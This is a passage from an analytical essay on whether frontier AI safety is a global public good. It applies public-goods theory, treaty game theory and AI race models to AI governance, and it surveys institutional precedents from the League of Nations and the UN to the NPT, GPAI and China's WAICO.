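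Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend the idea behind the political sense on philosophical grounds. They argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, which they distinguish from a right to help govern it. Their reasons include human rights, the unfairness of where people happen to be born, and the contribution of many generations and societies to the knowledge that inventors use. They admit that most present uses of AI are not necessary for securing anyone's human rights, and that they rely on several overlapping arguments because none is decisive alone.

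Their argument doesn't depend on AI being non-excludable. It supports sharing the benefits, for instance through joint ownership, but gives no reason to think that states are free riding. Chinese officials and the Venice scientists can therefore both talk of global public goods, though the officials want an institution to widen access to AI and the scientists want one to control its risks.

### Four objections

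**Safety work can also advance capabilities.** Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Research into how a model works internally may help people supervise it and also help them build a stronger one. A state that fears a rival's AI will hesitate to share such research. A company can also advertise a more capable product as progress on safety.

They reply by separating out the work that they think carries little of this risk: monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident-response plans and shutdown mechanisms. Alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable systems are harder to separate from work on capabilities.

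This partly answers the objection. States can share the first group, but the second includes much of what they would need to control systems more capable than today's. Developers already have a commercial reason to do research that improves their products, so the main danger with the second group is secrecy. They are more likely to neglect safety work that makes a product worse. After the directive, Anthropic trained a classifier, an automated filter, that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A developer with impatient customers would rather not accept that drawback if its competitors don't.

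A lead over rivals is a positional good, which is valuable because others have less of it. If military or economic advantage from AI is positional, one state's gain is another's loss, and states seem to have no common good to provide.

Suppose state A is ahead of state B and has developed a new safety technique. Sharing it would reduce the risk of a common catastrophe, which is worth 4 to each state. But it would also help B catch up, which is worth 5 to B and makes A worse off by 5. B's gain from catching up cancels A's loss, so the two states together would gain 8. A alone would lose 1, so it keeps the technique secret. If helping B catch up made A worse off by only 2, A would gain 2 by sharing.

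The public good exists in both cases, but rivalry affects which contributions a state is willing to make. The Venice scientists sensibly ask states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", distinct from competition over capabilities, and add that trusted verification has allowed specific agreements before despite geopolitical tensions. But their proposal works only for techniques that have little effect on a state's lead, and only if governments take the danger seriously. If A thought the catastrophe was a quarter as likely, its benefit would fall from 4 to 1, and it would keep even the second technique to itself. Calling safety a public good won't persuade a government to contribute if it fears its rival more than the technology. Competition between developers makes this worse, because caution slows them down as well as costing money.

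**Developers capture much of the benefit of safety themselves.** Customers avoid unreliable products, courts can award damages and governments can shut a model down. Safety may simply be a form of product quality, which companies have strong reasons to provide. Anthropic says that it doubled the number of staff working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. Since the directive, it has also been drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, although no treaty requires them to.

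The objection is right about ordinary failures and wrong about the largest ones, because a company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. Anthropic's latest funding round valued it at $965 billion, according to Ghaffary and Eastland. Imagine that a safeguard would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. It would be worth $100 billion to the world. To the owners of a company of that value, even if the disaster would wipe it out completely, the safeguard would be worth at most $9.65 billion. A safeguard costing $20 billion would be an excellent purchase for the world and a bad one for them. (They might also care about the victims, or be among them, but a business plan cannot rely on that.)

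Premise 3 therefore holds for harms too large for a developer to pay for, which are the harms the Venice scientists had in mind. It is much weaker for a chatbot that gives bad advice, because ordinary liability law and customers' complaints may give the developer most of the incentive it needs to fix the problem. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that if the label led governments to expect companies to give their safety advances away while bearing the cost, companies might invest less in them.

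**The label blurs responsibility.** A few companies and states create most of the risk from frontier models. Calling safety a global public good can make it look like a duty everyone shares, with the developers as only one group of contributors among many. Blomquist and colleagues take this worry seriously and connect it with climate talks, where poorer countries objected to equal duties for a problem that others had mostly caused. In response, the UN climate convention recognised "common but differentiated responsibilities".

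Legislators have already come close to conflating the two ideas. Biometric Update reports that a declaration by Parliamentarians for Global Action, signed by 58 legislators from 36 countries as of November 2026, insists that responsibility cannot rest only with the countries that build frontier models. Its stated reason is that other countries are putting AI into government services and critical infrastructure with no say over how developers build it. That is a good reason to give those countries a voice, and perhaps to hold them responsible for how they use AI, but not for how a laboratory elsewhere trains its models.

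Calling something a public good doesn't imply shared blame. The term describes who benefits and leaves open who should pay or hold back. Clean air is a public good, for example, but everyone can still see which factory is producing the smoke. Blomquist and colleagues suggest building up from national rules, as happened with nuclear power, where the Three Mile Island accident led to reforms in the United States before it contributed to international standards. National regulators can hold specific companies to account. But under this approach, regulators learn from accidents after they happen, which is tolerable only if the first serious one is small enough to learn from.

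### What survives

AI itself is not a global public good in the technical sense, with openly released weights as the main exception. People can still argue that everyone ought to have access to AI, but they have to do so on moral grounds and then deal with its owners.

The claim about safety holds only in a narrower form. Preventing a catastrophe that would cross borders is a global public good, and developers will tend to underinvest in it where the possible harm exceeds what they could lose. Published safety research is also a global public good, but states will hesitate to release the parts that would help a rival. Governments can pay for research from a common fund, as the Venice scientists proposed, and anyone can add to it. Preventing a catastrophe may also require a developer to delay or abandon a profitable model, and a country without such a developer cannot do this on another's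 behalf.

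## How a public good is supplied and what cooperation it needs

Paying for safety research and holding back a dangerous model need different kinds of cooperation. Economists attribute the difference to the aggregation technology, the rule by which separate contributions combine into the total supply of a good. They traditionally assumed that contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules apply to many important goods and free riding does much more damage under some rules than others.

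### Four rules for adding up effort

Suppose three states put efforts of 9, 9 and 2 into a common goal.

| Rule | What everyone gets | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 + 9 + 2 = 20 | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
| Minimum (weakest link) | 2 | Eradicating smallpox |
| Maximum (best shot) | 9 | Deflecting an asteroid |
| Threshold | The full benefit if the total reaches a fixed level, otherwise nothing: success at 18, failure at 21 | Staying short of a climate tipping point |

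An extra unit of effort from either the first or the third state raises the sum from 20 to 21. If it comes from the third state, it also raises the minimum from 2 to 3 but leaves the maximum at 9. If it comes from the first, it raises the maximum to 10 but leaves the minimum at 2. Without the extra unit, a threshold of 18 would be met even if the third state contributed nothing, while a threshold of 21 would not be met and the three states' efforts would produce none of the good.

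Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods in much the same way. Emissions cuts add up, so small emitters matter little; a review of the book gives Monaco and Montenegro as examples. Eradicating smallpox required every country to succeed, because one remaining outbreak could have reinfected everybody else. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) suggests that eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war, in which the World Health Organization had no authority to intervene. Stopping an asteroid takes only one state with a working rocket, though its leaders would still prefer another capable state to pay.

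Hirshleifer found that undersupply tends to be milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. In a weakest-link problem, a state that lets its effort fall below everyone else's reduces its own benefit, so it cannot free-ride. In a best-shot problem, one state's success makes all the other efforts useless, so every state has a reason to wait. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this prediction in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and their results strongly confirmed it. However, the weakest-link rule limits undersupply only where every state is able to contribute. A government that has lost control of half its territory keeps the minimum low even if it is willing to do more, and its neighbours would do better to help it than to add to their own efforts.

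### Which rule fits which AI goal

**Preventing any dangerous release** is a weakest-link problem. Blomquist and colleagues compare it to disease control, since unsafe development in one place could endanger everyone. They would give priority to basic safety and monitoring capacity wherever AI is developed or deployed, and they warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to countries with lighter rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Compute is so concentrated that few of those programmes can have come near the frontier, so for now there are only a few developers whose failures could be catastrophic. There will be more if dangerous capabilities become cheap to develop.

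**Finding a working safety method** is closer to a best-shot problem. Blomquist and colleagues mention formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. If one team succeeds, everyone can use the result, but nobody knows in advance which team that will be, so funding only the favourite would be a mistake. If three independent teams each have a 30% chance of success, there is a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. The method then has to reach every developer whose model could do serious damage, which is a weakest-link problem. Similarly, one laboratory can invent a vaccine, but eradicating the disease requires every country to use it.

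**Slowing a race** depends on the developer who slows down least. If two laboratories pause and a third does not, frontier AI keeps advancing at the third one's pace. Barrett treats mutual restraint as a separate category, in which states agree on what they should not do. A laboratory that keeps going while others pause may profit greatly, unlike a state that neglects its smallpox vaccinations.

**Common testing standards** are closest to the sum rule, because many institutions can each add tests, data and expertise. Blomquist and colleagues classify them as aggregate efforts.

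### A treaty that has to enforce itself

There is no world government to make states join a treaty. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore asked which agreements could survive without a third party to enforce them. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out a version of this analysis simple enough to solve by hand.

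In a simple model, ten equal states each choose whether to contribute to a public good. A state that contributes gives up 2.5, and every state, including the contributor, gains 1. A state acting alone would give up 2.5 to gain 1, so it does not contribute. States that sign a treaty decide together what is best for the signatories as a group, while each state outside the treaty decides for itself.

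| Contributing members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.5 | (none) |

Two members would lose by contributing, so they would contribute nothing and everyone would get zero. With three members, each gets 0.5. If one left, the other two would stop contributing and the leaver would get zero, so all three stay. With four members, each gets 1.5, but a member that left would get 3 because the other three would keep contributing, so it leaves. The same holds for every larger coalition, because a member that leaves always saves 2.5 and loses only 1. The stable treaty therefore has three members and produces 22.5 in total, compared with 75 if all ten took part.

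In general, the stable number of participating states is the smallest whole number above the cost of a contribution divided by its benefit to each state. If a contribution cost 9.5 and gave each state a benefit of 1, all ten states would join, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett concludes that states can sustain worldwide cooperation in this way only when there is little to gain from it.

The ten states can't hold the coalition together by threatening to stop contributing if one leaves, because the threat isn't credible. After one departure, the other nine would get 6.5 each by continuing and nothing by stopping, so the state that left would expect them to continue. A clause under which the treaty takes effect only when all ten have ratified it has the same weakness, since nine willing states would be tempted to rewrite the clause. Even though Barrett assumes that members always keep their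 promises, the coalition stays at three, because a state can avoid the obligation by not signing.

The result depends on the assumptions that states are identical, that each contribution is worth the same however many others there are, that nobody pays anyone to join, and that members cannot penalise outsiders. Real treaties can be much larger. Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which restricts trade with non-members. Ozone depletion was also an easier problem because, by Barrett's calculation, every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did.

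Frontier AI fits the assumption of equal states least well, because the United States and China dominate the field. In Barrett's game, two players can always sustain full cooperation if they are patient and can observe each other's actions. A small coalition is a poor result for the climate, but it might cover most of the activity that matters for restraint in frontier AI, as long as its members can observe each other's conduct.

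### When disaster lies beyond a threshold

The incentives in this example change if a catastrophe will cost each state 20 unless all ten contribute, and every state knows this. If the other nine contribute, the tenth pays 2.5 and gains 21 (the usual benefit of 1 plus the avoided loss of 20), so it has no reason to leave. If hardly any others contribute, though, its own contribution is still a waste of money. Cooperation now depends on each state being confident that the others will take part, rather than on overcoming a temptation to cheat. A treaty is good at providing that confidence.

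The effect disappears if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose any single contribution has a 5% chance of being the one that averts the disaster. The avoided loss is then worth an expected 1 to the contributing state, which brings its total benefit to 2. Because contributing costs 2.5, the state does not contribute, although its contribution would bring the ten states a combined benefit of 20.

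Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, derives both results for climate change. He finds that treaties can easily coordinate states around a known threshold if the benefits are high relative to the costs. Uncertainty about the threshold normally makes coordination collapse, but uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes no difference. Experiments in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* show the same pattern. Barrett and Dannenberg also tested how much uncertainty players can tolerate and found that the players' behaviour changes sharply around a certain level of uncertainty.

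The danger point for AI is probably too uncertain for governments to cooperate reliably in avoiding it. Nobody can say how capable a system would have to be before people permanently lost control of it. Better evaluations could make it rational for states to keep a promise they would otherwise break, if they located that point precisely enough. It is unclear whether anyone can do so.

### The race to be first

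*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who, unlike Barrett's states, gain from being ahead of each other. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

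Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous. In a five-team race where no team has any information, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

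Surprisingly, information can make a race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. When every team can see the ranking, the leader always wins, but it has to limit its safety level to the size of its lead. If it is 0.3 ahead of the second team, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level the second team would find it worthwhile to take the risk and overtake. Close races are therefore very dangerous, since the leader chooses little safety.

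Neither effect always holds. If enmity is low and cutting corners brings a large advantage, publishing every team's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

The model is very simplified. Each team decides once and cannot react to the others. The model also assumes that disaster hurts all firms equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *To regulate or not* (2019) drops that assumption. In its model, unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but they alone bear the risk, an assumption that fits a product failure better than a worldwide catastrophe.

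Later work supports the basic mechanism. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that fragmenting an industry shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The second finding matters because people who respond to each other might also hold back together, although governments may behave differently from players in a laboratory game.

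### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Whether rivals can both hold back from racing depends on which game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced than if both did. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
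| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A races either way, and so does B.

Now suppose that racing by either side causes expected damage of 2 to each side. Subtracting 2 from both payoffs in every cell where someone races gives an assurance game.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
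|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does, but still races if B races. It is therefore stable for both to hold back or for both to race. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would race even if it were certain that B was holding back, unless racing carried a penalty greater than 1.

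Much of the disagreement about AI races is about which payoff table applies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma, but overestimate the prize and overlook how their own racing makes an opponent more likely to race. This argument is persuasive if the opponent would otherwise have held back, but has little force if the opponent is already racing.

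*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the most pessimistic conclusion, that players in its model race however large the catastrophe would be. The loss is the same for both players whoever moves first, so it doesn't affect how moving first compares with being beaten. The right-hand column of the assurance table shows how this can happen. Once B races, A loses the same 2 whether or not it races too, so only the other payoffs affect A's choice.

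*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful answer by letting two firms adjust their speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises steadily in the background. When the more capable firm's model passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk may grow as the model gets further ahead of the threshold. If the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone). At intermediate risk, racing and "pacing" are both equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. Doubling the damage to 4 when both sides race in the second table would imitate the high-risk case. A would then get −3 by joining B's race and −2 by staying out, so it would hold back whatever B did.

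The two papers differ on whether a player's own restraint makes disaster less likely. It does if two firms are close together and each can stop and watch the other, but not if a rival is about to launch a fatal system regardless. The first situation is more like how companies release models, one after another, though it could turn into the second near the end of a race. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race.

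In their model, pacing also becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal capabilities until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information was harmful, but the teams they modelled moved only once and had no agreement to monitor. Publishing a league table of laboratories during an unrestrained race might well make the race worse, but rivals that have agreed to slow down need to know what each other is doing.

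Fudenberg and Koh note that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing the frontier, and that the heads of several other American AI firms voiced support. These statements are only weak evidence of an assurance game. In both tables each side gains when the other holds back, so a firm that intended to race would have the same reason to praise restraint.

### Could one leading state supply safety alone?

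Such signals would not matter if one state could provide safety by itself, as a privileged group of one. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of a great power that sets and enforces standards to serve its own interests while preserving its technological advantage. The race model offers another argument, because a lead lets a team take fewer risks. In the version where everyone's capability is known, a team whose lead is at least as large as its enmity takes no risk. On this view, the world is safest when a careful state is far ahead, and sharing technology with rivals would be reckless.

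The argument is sound for research, because a rich state that fears an accident has enough reason to fund the search for a safety method and publish the result. It can also slow down its own laboratories when it has a long lead.

But long leads are rare in the model. With a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 1, the leader is far enough ahead for full safety in only 25% of two-team races and 3% of five-team races. A leader that slows down also uses up its advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower always races, and the leader pauses only until either safety or the follower has caught up. Blomquist and colleagues add that great powers acting alone may provoke more racing. The experiment with lagging players suggests that the state left behind would be the one to cut corners.

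A leading state can therefore pay for the best shot, but it cannot supply another country's restraint. If it tried to compel that restraint by force or by cutting off chips, it would no longer be providing a public good on its own, because the result would depend on how the other country responded.

### The institution each structure calls for

| Structure | AI goal | Main obstacle | Function an institution has to perform |
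|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Building up tests and shared data | Each state waits for others to pay | Agree on shares and collect them |
| Weakest link | Preventing any dangerous release | Some states or developers cannot or will not take precautions | Set minimum standards, inspect, and help those that lack the capacity |
| Best shot | Finding a working safety method | Capable states wait for each other, or keep the result secret | Fund several strong teams and spread what they find |
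| Threshold | Staying below a dangerous level of capability | Nobody knows where the level is | Measure the danger and agree on a limit |
| Assurance game | Slowing a race that both sides fear | Each side doubts the other | Verify that both are holding back |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Slowing a race that each side wants to win | Cheating pays | Verify, and impose a cost on cheats |

Some shared rules need no policing because a country that broke them would mainly inconvenience itself. One example is the coordination of international time, which Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) lists among the global public goods that Barrett discussed in a talk. A common format for reporting AI incidents might work the same way, and states could agree on one without inspectors or penalties.

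Restraint is harder, partly because governments may not know whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, and the answer may change as they learn more about the danger. They can still start with verification. It may be enough to sustain the agreement in an assurance game, and in a prisoner's dilemma governments have to detect cheating before they can penalise it.

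## Membership: who must be inside and what it costs to bring them in

Which countries an institution must include, and how much it is worth offering them to join, depend on the institution's task. A common research fund gets smaller if a country with a capable AI developer refuses to contribute, but an agreement on restraint may be worthless without that country.

Founders can open an organisation to every country (universal membership), limit it to a few (a minilateral body) or give members different rights and duties (tiered membership). The United Nations is both universal and tiered, since almost every state belongs but only five have a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council.

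Companies can take part without being members. Normally only states and some organisations of states can join a treaty, so an AI treaty would reach companies like OpenAI or Alibaba through the laws of their home countries. Some international organisations give business a larger role. In the International Labour Organization, each country sends four delegates, two from the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate has a vote. The International Telecommunication Union lets companies pay to join its technical work but leaves decisions on its treaties to governments. AI developers should probably have a similar technical role, because they know their models best. Letting them vote on limits they would have to obey is much harder to defend.

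A treaty on AI chips would need to cover TSMC, which is based in Taiwan, but China claims the island and most governments do not recognise it as a state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem in 2002 by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", a category already in its rules. The drafters of an AI treaty could include a similar category, if China agreed.

### The League's missing powers

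The League's Covenant formed the first part of the Treaty of Versailles, so the US Senate had to approve both together. Many Republicans objected to Article 10, in which members promised to protect each other's territory against attack. Their leader, Henry Cabot Lodge, was willing to join the League with reservations, one of which let Congress decide whether to act on that promise. President Wilson told Democrats to vote against Lodge's terms. On 19 November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty both with the reservations (39 to 55) and without them (38 to 53). On 19 March 1920 a version with reservations won a majority, 49 to 35, but fell seven votes short of the required two thirds.

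Many Americans had supported the idea of a league of nations. Lopez-Claros and colleagues describe the League to Enforce Peace, an American association with 300,000 members that had campaigned for one. Most senators who voted in March 1920 were willing to join on Lodge's terms, but Wilson thought those terms conceded too much.

| Power | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France | 1920 | Stayed until the League dissolved in 1946 |
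| United States | Never | |
| Japan | 1920 | Gave notice in March 1933 |
| Italy | 1920 | Gave notice in December 1937 |
| Germany | September 1926 | Gave notice in October 1933 |
| Soviet Union | September 1934 | The Council expelled it in December 1939 for invading Finland |

Even leaving out the United States, the other six never sat on the Council together, because Japan and Germany had stopped attending before the Soviet Union joined.

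Article 1 of the League of Nations Covenant let a member leave after two years' notice if it had fulfilled its international obligations. Japan gave notice a month after the Assembly condemned its occupation of Manchuria, and nobody held it to that condition. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, but Indonesia still walked out in 1965 and came back the next year. In an AI institution, a long notice period would protect the other members only if the departing state kept to the rules until it left, which Japan did not. Such a period still looks attractive because two years would cover between three and six doublings in the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete, if that length keeps doubling every four to seven months.

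### Did absence cause the failure?

Historians disagree about how much American membership in the League would have mattered. Cooper's history of the Senate fight, *Breaking the Heart of the World* (2001), concludes that Wilson was right about the League and that his defeat did lasting damage. Steiner's *The Lights That Failed* (2005) describes the League as an addition to great-power politics that could achieve only what the strongest states were willing to use it for. If Steiner is right, American membership would have changed little unless the US government had also wanted to act.

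The Manchurian crisis supports Steiner. An American representative joined the League Council's discussions of the crisis in October 1931, and an American general later served on the League's commission of inquiry, but President Hoover opposed economic sanctions. Italy's attack on Ethiopia in 1935 is better evidence for Cooper, because American absence left a gap in any embargo. League members hesitated to stop selling Italy oil partly because they feared that American companies would supply it instead.

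Japan and Germany left the League of Nations mostly because Japan had already chosen conquest and Germany rearmament, and the League could have kept them only by accepting both. Better membership terms might have brought in the United States in 1920, but it is hard to think of any that would have kept Japan in 1933 without defeating the League's purpose.

### The veto as an entrance fee

The UN's planners were determined not to lose the United States again, and they also needed the Soviet Union. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, told senators in 1944 that their government would not stay in the new organisation for a day without a veto.

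At Dumbarton Oaks, the Washington mansion where the four powers met that year, delegates agreed that enforcement would need the consent of every permanent member, but not on whether a permanent member should vote on a dispute to which it was a party. Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, insisted that it should. The British and Americans disagreed, and the delegates left the question open.

Stalin accepted President Roosevelt's compromise at Yalta in February 1945. Parties to a dispute would abstain while the Council tried to settle it peacefully, but a permanent member could veto sanctions or military action, including measures against itself. The Soviet Union also obtained separate General Assembly seats for two of its republics, Ukraine and Belarus.

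At the San Francisco conference, Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, led the smaller states in trying to remove the veto over the peaceful settlement of disputes. His amendment failed by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. During the debate, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a draft of the Charter to show delegates that rejecting the veto would mean destroying the Charter. The great powers made one concession. Soviet negotiators had wanted the veto to cover even whether the Council could discuss a dispute, but Stalin dropped this demand in June after an American envoy appealed to him in Moscow.

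No permanent member of the Security Council has left the UN in more than 80 years. The trade-off is that the Council cannot coerce any of the five, which are among the states whose wars would do the most harm.

### Unequal duties inside one treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, gives its members different duties. A state counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

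About 190 states accepted this lopsided bargain. Most had no bomb to give up and benefited because the treaty also restrained their neighbours. Many also relied on American or Soviet protection. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and today there are nine. It is uncertain how much the treaty kept that number down, because the two superpowers also pressured their allies not to build bombs.

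The inequality did reduce the treaty's membership. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, under a clause that requires only three months' notice. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to trade with India, so a state that had refused the treaty's duties received one of the main rewards of membership.

Countries would be harder to persuade to join a similar treaty for AI. A country without nuclear weapons can still generate nuclear power, but a country that renounced frontier models might be giving up the civilian benefits along with the dangers. It would also be difficult to decide which states belong in each tier. Nobody can fake or dispute a nuclear test before a fixed date, whereas a training run can be hidden, and a list of frontier developers goes out of date within months. Poorer states might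 accept two tiers if those in the lower tier kept the right to use powerful models and gave up only the right to train them. The upper-tier states would then have to make that access hard to withdraw, and the US directive of June 2026 gives others reason to doubt that they would.

### Breadth against depth

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They warned that states often comply because treaties require very little of them. In a 1998 article they argued that an organisation can reach deeper cooperation by starting with its keenest members and admitting others later than by starting with everyone.

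Suppose five states would accept burdens of at most 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1. A treaty sets one burden for all its members, and a state that finds it too heavy stays out and does nothing.

| Burden on each member | Members | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |

If states' efforts add up, as with building test suites, the best treaty includes only three of the five states. If the result depends on the weakest link, a treaty achieves nothing unless all five join, so the best option is a weak treaty that they can all sign. Weakening a treaty a lot to bring in more states is therefore worthwhile when any outsider could cause the disaster, but only slight weakening is justified when outsiders merely fail to help.

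With a separate tier for each state, the five would contribute 28 in total, more than under any single rule. But each would have a reason to claim it belonged in a lower tier.

### Paying members and taxing outsiders

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a way to broaden membership without weakening commitments as much. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members, making it less attractive to stay out. In his model, no substantial climate agreement was stable without penalties, but fairly small tariffs could hold together a large coalition at a moderate carbon price.

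In the earlier example of ten states, any member of a treaty with more than three members gains 1.5 by leaving. If every member imposes a penalty of 0.2 on each outsider, a state facing nine members would lose 1.8 by staying out, so it joins, but a state facing five members would lose only 1, so it stays out. Such a club needs a critical mass of members before its penalties can bring in states that would otherwise stay out.

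Access to advanced chips is an obvious reward for an AI club to offer its members, because few firms control the supply. The threat to withhold chips is strongest against countries that have no prospect of making their own, but few of those countries could build a frontier model anyway. The threat is weaker against China, because a permanent embargo would give Chinese firms a strong reason to catch up in chipmaking. Exclusion is also a weaker threat if outsiders can download good open models.

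### A club that asked for little

The Global Partnership on AI began as a Franco-Canadian plan for an AI equivalent of the UN's climate science panel. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) says that every G7 member except the United States supported the plan at the Biarritz summit. The US joined as a founding member in 2020, partly to shape the body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The Trump administration also had the name changed because it disliked the resemblance to the climate panel's.

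The partnership started with 15 members and had 29 by 2024, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. That July it announced a merger with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies.

The Global Partnership on AI struggled more with ownership, funding and purpose than with membership. According to Brookings, centres in Montreal and Paris ran nearly all the substantive work, so other members felt little ownership of it. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind, and the unstable budget led to frequent staff turnover. Experts expected to recommend policy, while several governments insisted that the partnership stick to practical tools. By Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's measure, it was shallow from the start, even though its founders could choose like-minded members.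 Its shallowness probably helps to explain why it could nearly double in size.

Brookings still defends starting small, and offers a better example in the OECD's 2019 AI principles. These grew out of G7 meetings and then became the basis for principles adopted by the G20, which includes China. A small group can write rules that outsiders later accept, at least when the rules are general and impose little burden.

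### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's rival organisation, usually called WAICO, is formally far more open. Anna Sytnik (Сытник), a Russian specialist on the BRICS group of large emerging economies, describes its founding agreement in her commentary *Интеллектуальное большинство*. Any state may join, and each member has one vote on the council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. The agreement covers only civilian AI and does not require arbitration of disputes. The council can accept money from governments, companies and individuals, with no limit on the share that one donor may provide.

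According to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), 29 states signed on 16 July 2026, ten of them African and twelve Asian. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August, China's foreign minister counted 38 founders. They include seven of the eleven BRICS members, but not India or any member of the G7 or the European Union. Sytnik thinks India could join if WAICO gave members real influence over its decisions.

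After the signing, China's legislature approved the agreement in November, according to Mchunu (2026), *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, a blog post relaying a Foreign Ministry briefing. Russia has also accepted it. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, though this may be only the date of Russia's decree. SANA's *باكستان تنضم إلى منظمة عالمية في الذكاء الاصطناعي تقودها الصين* reports that Pakistan's foreign minister told his country's senate that about 50 states had joined and that the governing board would probably meet for the first time in mid-December. The figure of 38 is better supported than the minister's figure of about 50.

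On paper, China has no veto and the other members could outvote it. But China has less need of a veto because the organisation has little power to impose anything on it. China also has influence beyond its vote, because it hosts the headquarters and has most of the technology that other members want. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official at a WAICO meeting in Beijing called for affordable access to computing power and models for all countries.

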